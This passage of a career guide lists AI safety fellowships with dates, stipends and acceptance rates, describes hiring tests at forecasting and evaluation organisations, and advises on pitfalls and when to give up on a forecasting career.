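| Pivotal, London | 9 weeks, 29 June to 28 August 2026 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus meals and some help with housing | 3 May 2026 |
| MATS, autumn | 10 weeks, 28 September to 4 December 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | 7 June 2026 |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months, 18 January to 9 April 2027 | $21,000 | 12 July 2026 |
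| MATS, winter, Berkeley or London | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | 6 September 2026 |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks, 18 January to 26 March 2027 | £10,000, plus meals during working hours | 13 September 2026 |
| IAPS, Washington, London or remote | 3 months, 22 February to 14 May 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Closed |

All of these deadlines have passed, so someone starting now should prepare for the next rounds. Applications often close months before a programme begins. The deadline in Reuben (2026), *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, was four months before the first day, and GovAI's was six. Most people will have to apply while still working on their research project. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, which makes it easier to fit around other plans.

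More experienced people can apply for the MATS Residency, which accepts up to 30 people a year, according to MATS's *Applications for the 2027 Winter intake open on August 25th, 2026*. The residency's next application window opens in March.

MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants to its main fellowship. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of several years of applications, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. Someone with a 5.5 percent chance at each of four programmes would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because programmes are likely to reject an applicant for the same weaknesses.

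A rejection from MATS is weaker evidence of a person's ability than it seems. In three earlier cohorts, the applications as a whole explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. An online coding test predicted who would get in, but not who would do well. Performance could be compared only among people MATS admitted, who are more alike than the whole pool of applicants, so the applications may be better at identifying people who would struggle than these results suggest. The analysis also found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped more than any other kind, and that reviewers seemed to mark down text written by AI.

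Fellows who do well can often stay longer. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80 percent of fellows who apply for one get it. It also reports that 75 percent of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Many of them would probably have done so anyway, since MATS selects people who are already committed to the field.

Short contracts are easier to combine with another job, though many pay badly. The *State of AI Report 2026* offered a research assistant up to $3,000 for about 30 days of work, or roughly $12.50 an hour for eight-hour days. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) pays part-time research assistants from $20 an hour, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand. Its *Student Research Assistant* contract is for undergraduates and master's students, and FRI is willing to help them develop in the role. FutureSearch has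 looked for a contractor to write research tasks for training and testing AI models, which would suit someone patient enough to trace a claim through financial documents.

### What employers ask candidates to do

Forecasting employers rely heavily on samples of work. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes four stages. Staff read anonymised answers from the application form before they look at any CVs. Selected applicants then do a paid skills test, which usually takes a couple of hours. One to three staff members interview some of those applicants, and the last stage is a paid two-week work trial. Another version of the process consists of screening questions that take between 20 minutes and a few hours, interviews and a second screening, with no mention of a trial. Applicants should ask which version applies to their role, because someone with a full-time job may need to save two weeks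 of leave for the trial. Epoch AI will consider other arrangements for people who can't manage two weeks.

The first readers at Epoch AI don't see names or CVs, so a high ranking or a well-known former employer won't make up for a weak answer. Epoch AI also asks applicants not to send a cover letter. The first two steps of the procedure help mainly as practice for the screening questions, which are likely to involve making an estimate and explaining it.

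METR's *Careers* page lists a coding test, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days, though not every candidate does all of them. METR generally pays for the tests and trials and reimburses travel costs. It warns that people have pretended to recruit on its behalf, and says it never asks candidates for money.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave applicants for its strategy fellowship a one-hour test, a paid writing trial of five to ten hours, and three or four interviews. Applicants for the assistant's job usually do a paid ten-hour test and one 45-minute interview. A good way to prepare is to pick an unfamiliar question, such as how much electricity an AI company used last year, and spend two hours writing an answer with a range and the reasons for it. A friend who knows the subject can then say whether the range was too narrow.

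Some organisations also collect expressions of interest. Epoch AI says it doesn't look through these regularly, so it is better to apply for an advertised role when there is one.

### Ways to waste this stage

Chasing a leaderboard ranking is the most obvious trap. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Abramovitch says he is still ranked eighth on Manifold, more than two years after he stopped forecasting there. A ranking that lasts through two years of inactivity is weak evidence of current skill. Anyone answering questions they don't care about to gain a few places would be better off starting the research project.

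Easy questions can also make a record look better than it is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers only questions with a 5 percent chance of a yes can expect a Brier score of about 0.05. An equally well-calibrated forecaster whose questions have a 40 percent chance can expect 0.24, which is worse only because the questions are harder. Beginners should therefore compare themselves with other people on the same questions. Some contests discourage skipping hard questions by giving forecasters the group's median score on any question they don't answer.

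A subtler mistake is to adopt the effective altruism community's dates for transformative AI without working through the reasons. If twenty friends all expect it in 2029, they may have taken the date from the same two researchers, and their agreement would then be worth little more than two opinions. In an online debate about superforecasters, one participant argued that when everyone adjusts towards everyone else, the group has fewer new ideas and its members can't explain their own beliefs. Another replied that people should argue for their own view but allow for other people's when they act. That seems sensible for a job applicant, who may have to defend a date in an interview but shouldn't resign from a good job because of it.

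Deferring to professional forecasters is no safer. A former Metaculus employee in the same debate had questioned many of them about AI and often found that they didn't know the arguments for expecting it to transform the world and weren't interested in them. Forecasters can guard against both kinds of deference by writing down their own probability before looking at anyone else's. If they keep both numbers, they can check after 50 or 60 questions whether moving towards the crowd improved their scores.

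### When to stop

Setting limits before starting helps, because people find it hard to judge something fairly after spending a year on it. Someone might decide to stop after 150 hours if neither their forecasts nor their research has gone well, or after a year if no employer has offered them paid work.

A forecaster who is still far behind the crowd after 60 varied questions and isn't improving probably shouldn't plan a career around their judgment. They might still be good at collecting data or writing questions. Failing to finish the research project is a worse sign. Someone who had the time and chose the subject but kept finding reasons to avoid the work probably won't enjoy doing it all week. It is also a bad sign if several people in the field read the finished piece and none can think of anyone who would use it.

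Rejections are informative only when there are several. Suppose strong candidates get an offer from 15 percent of their applications and weak ones from 3 percent, and an applicant thinks they are equally likely to be strong or weak. After one rejection, the chance that they are strong falls only from 50 to 47 percent. After ten unrelated rejections, it is about 21 percent. The stage at which they are rejected also matters. Someone who keeps reaching the last interview may just need more attempts. Someone who does badly on several work tests has some evidence about their fit for the work, and should ask for feedback before applying again.

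Some people should stop the procedure early even though they are doing well. For example, someone who gets a good offer in safety research or policy can take it and keep forecasting in the evenings.
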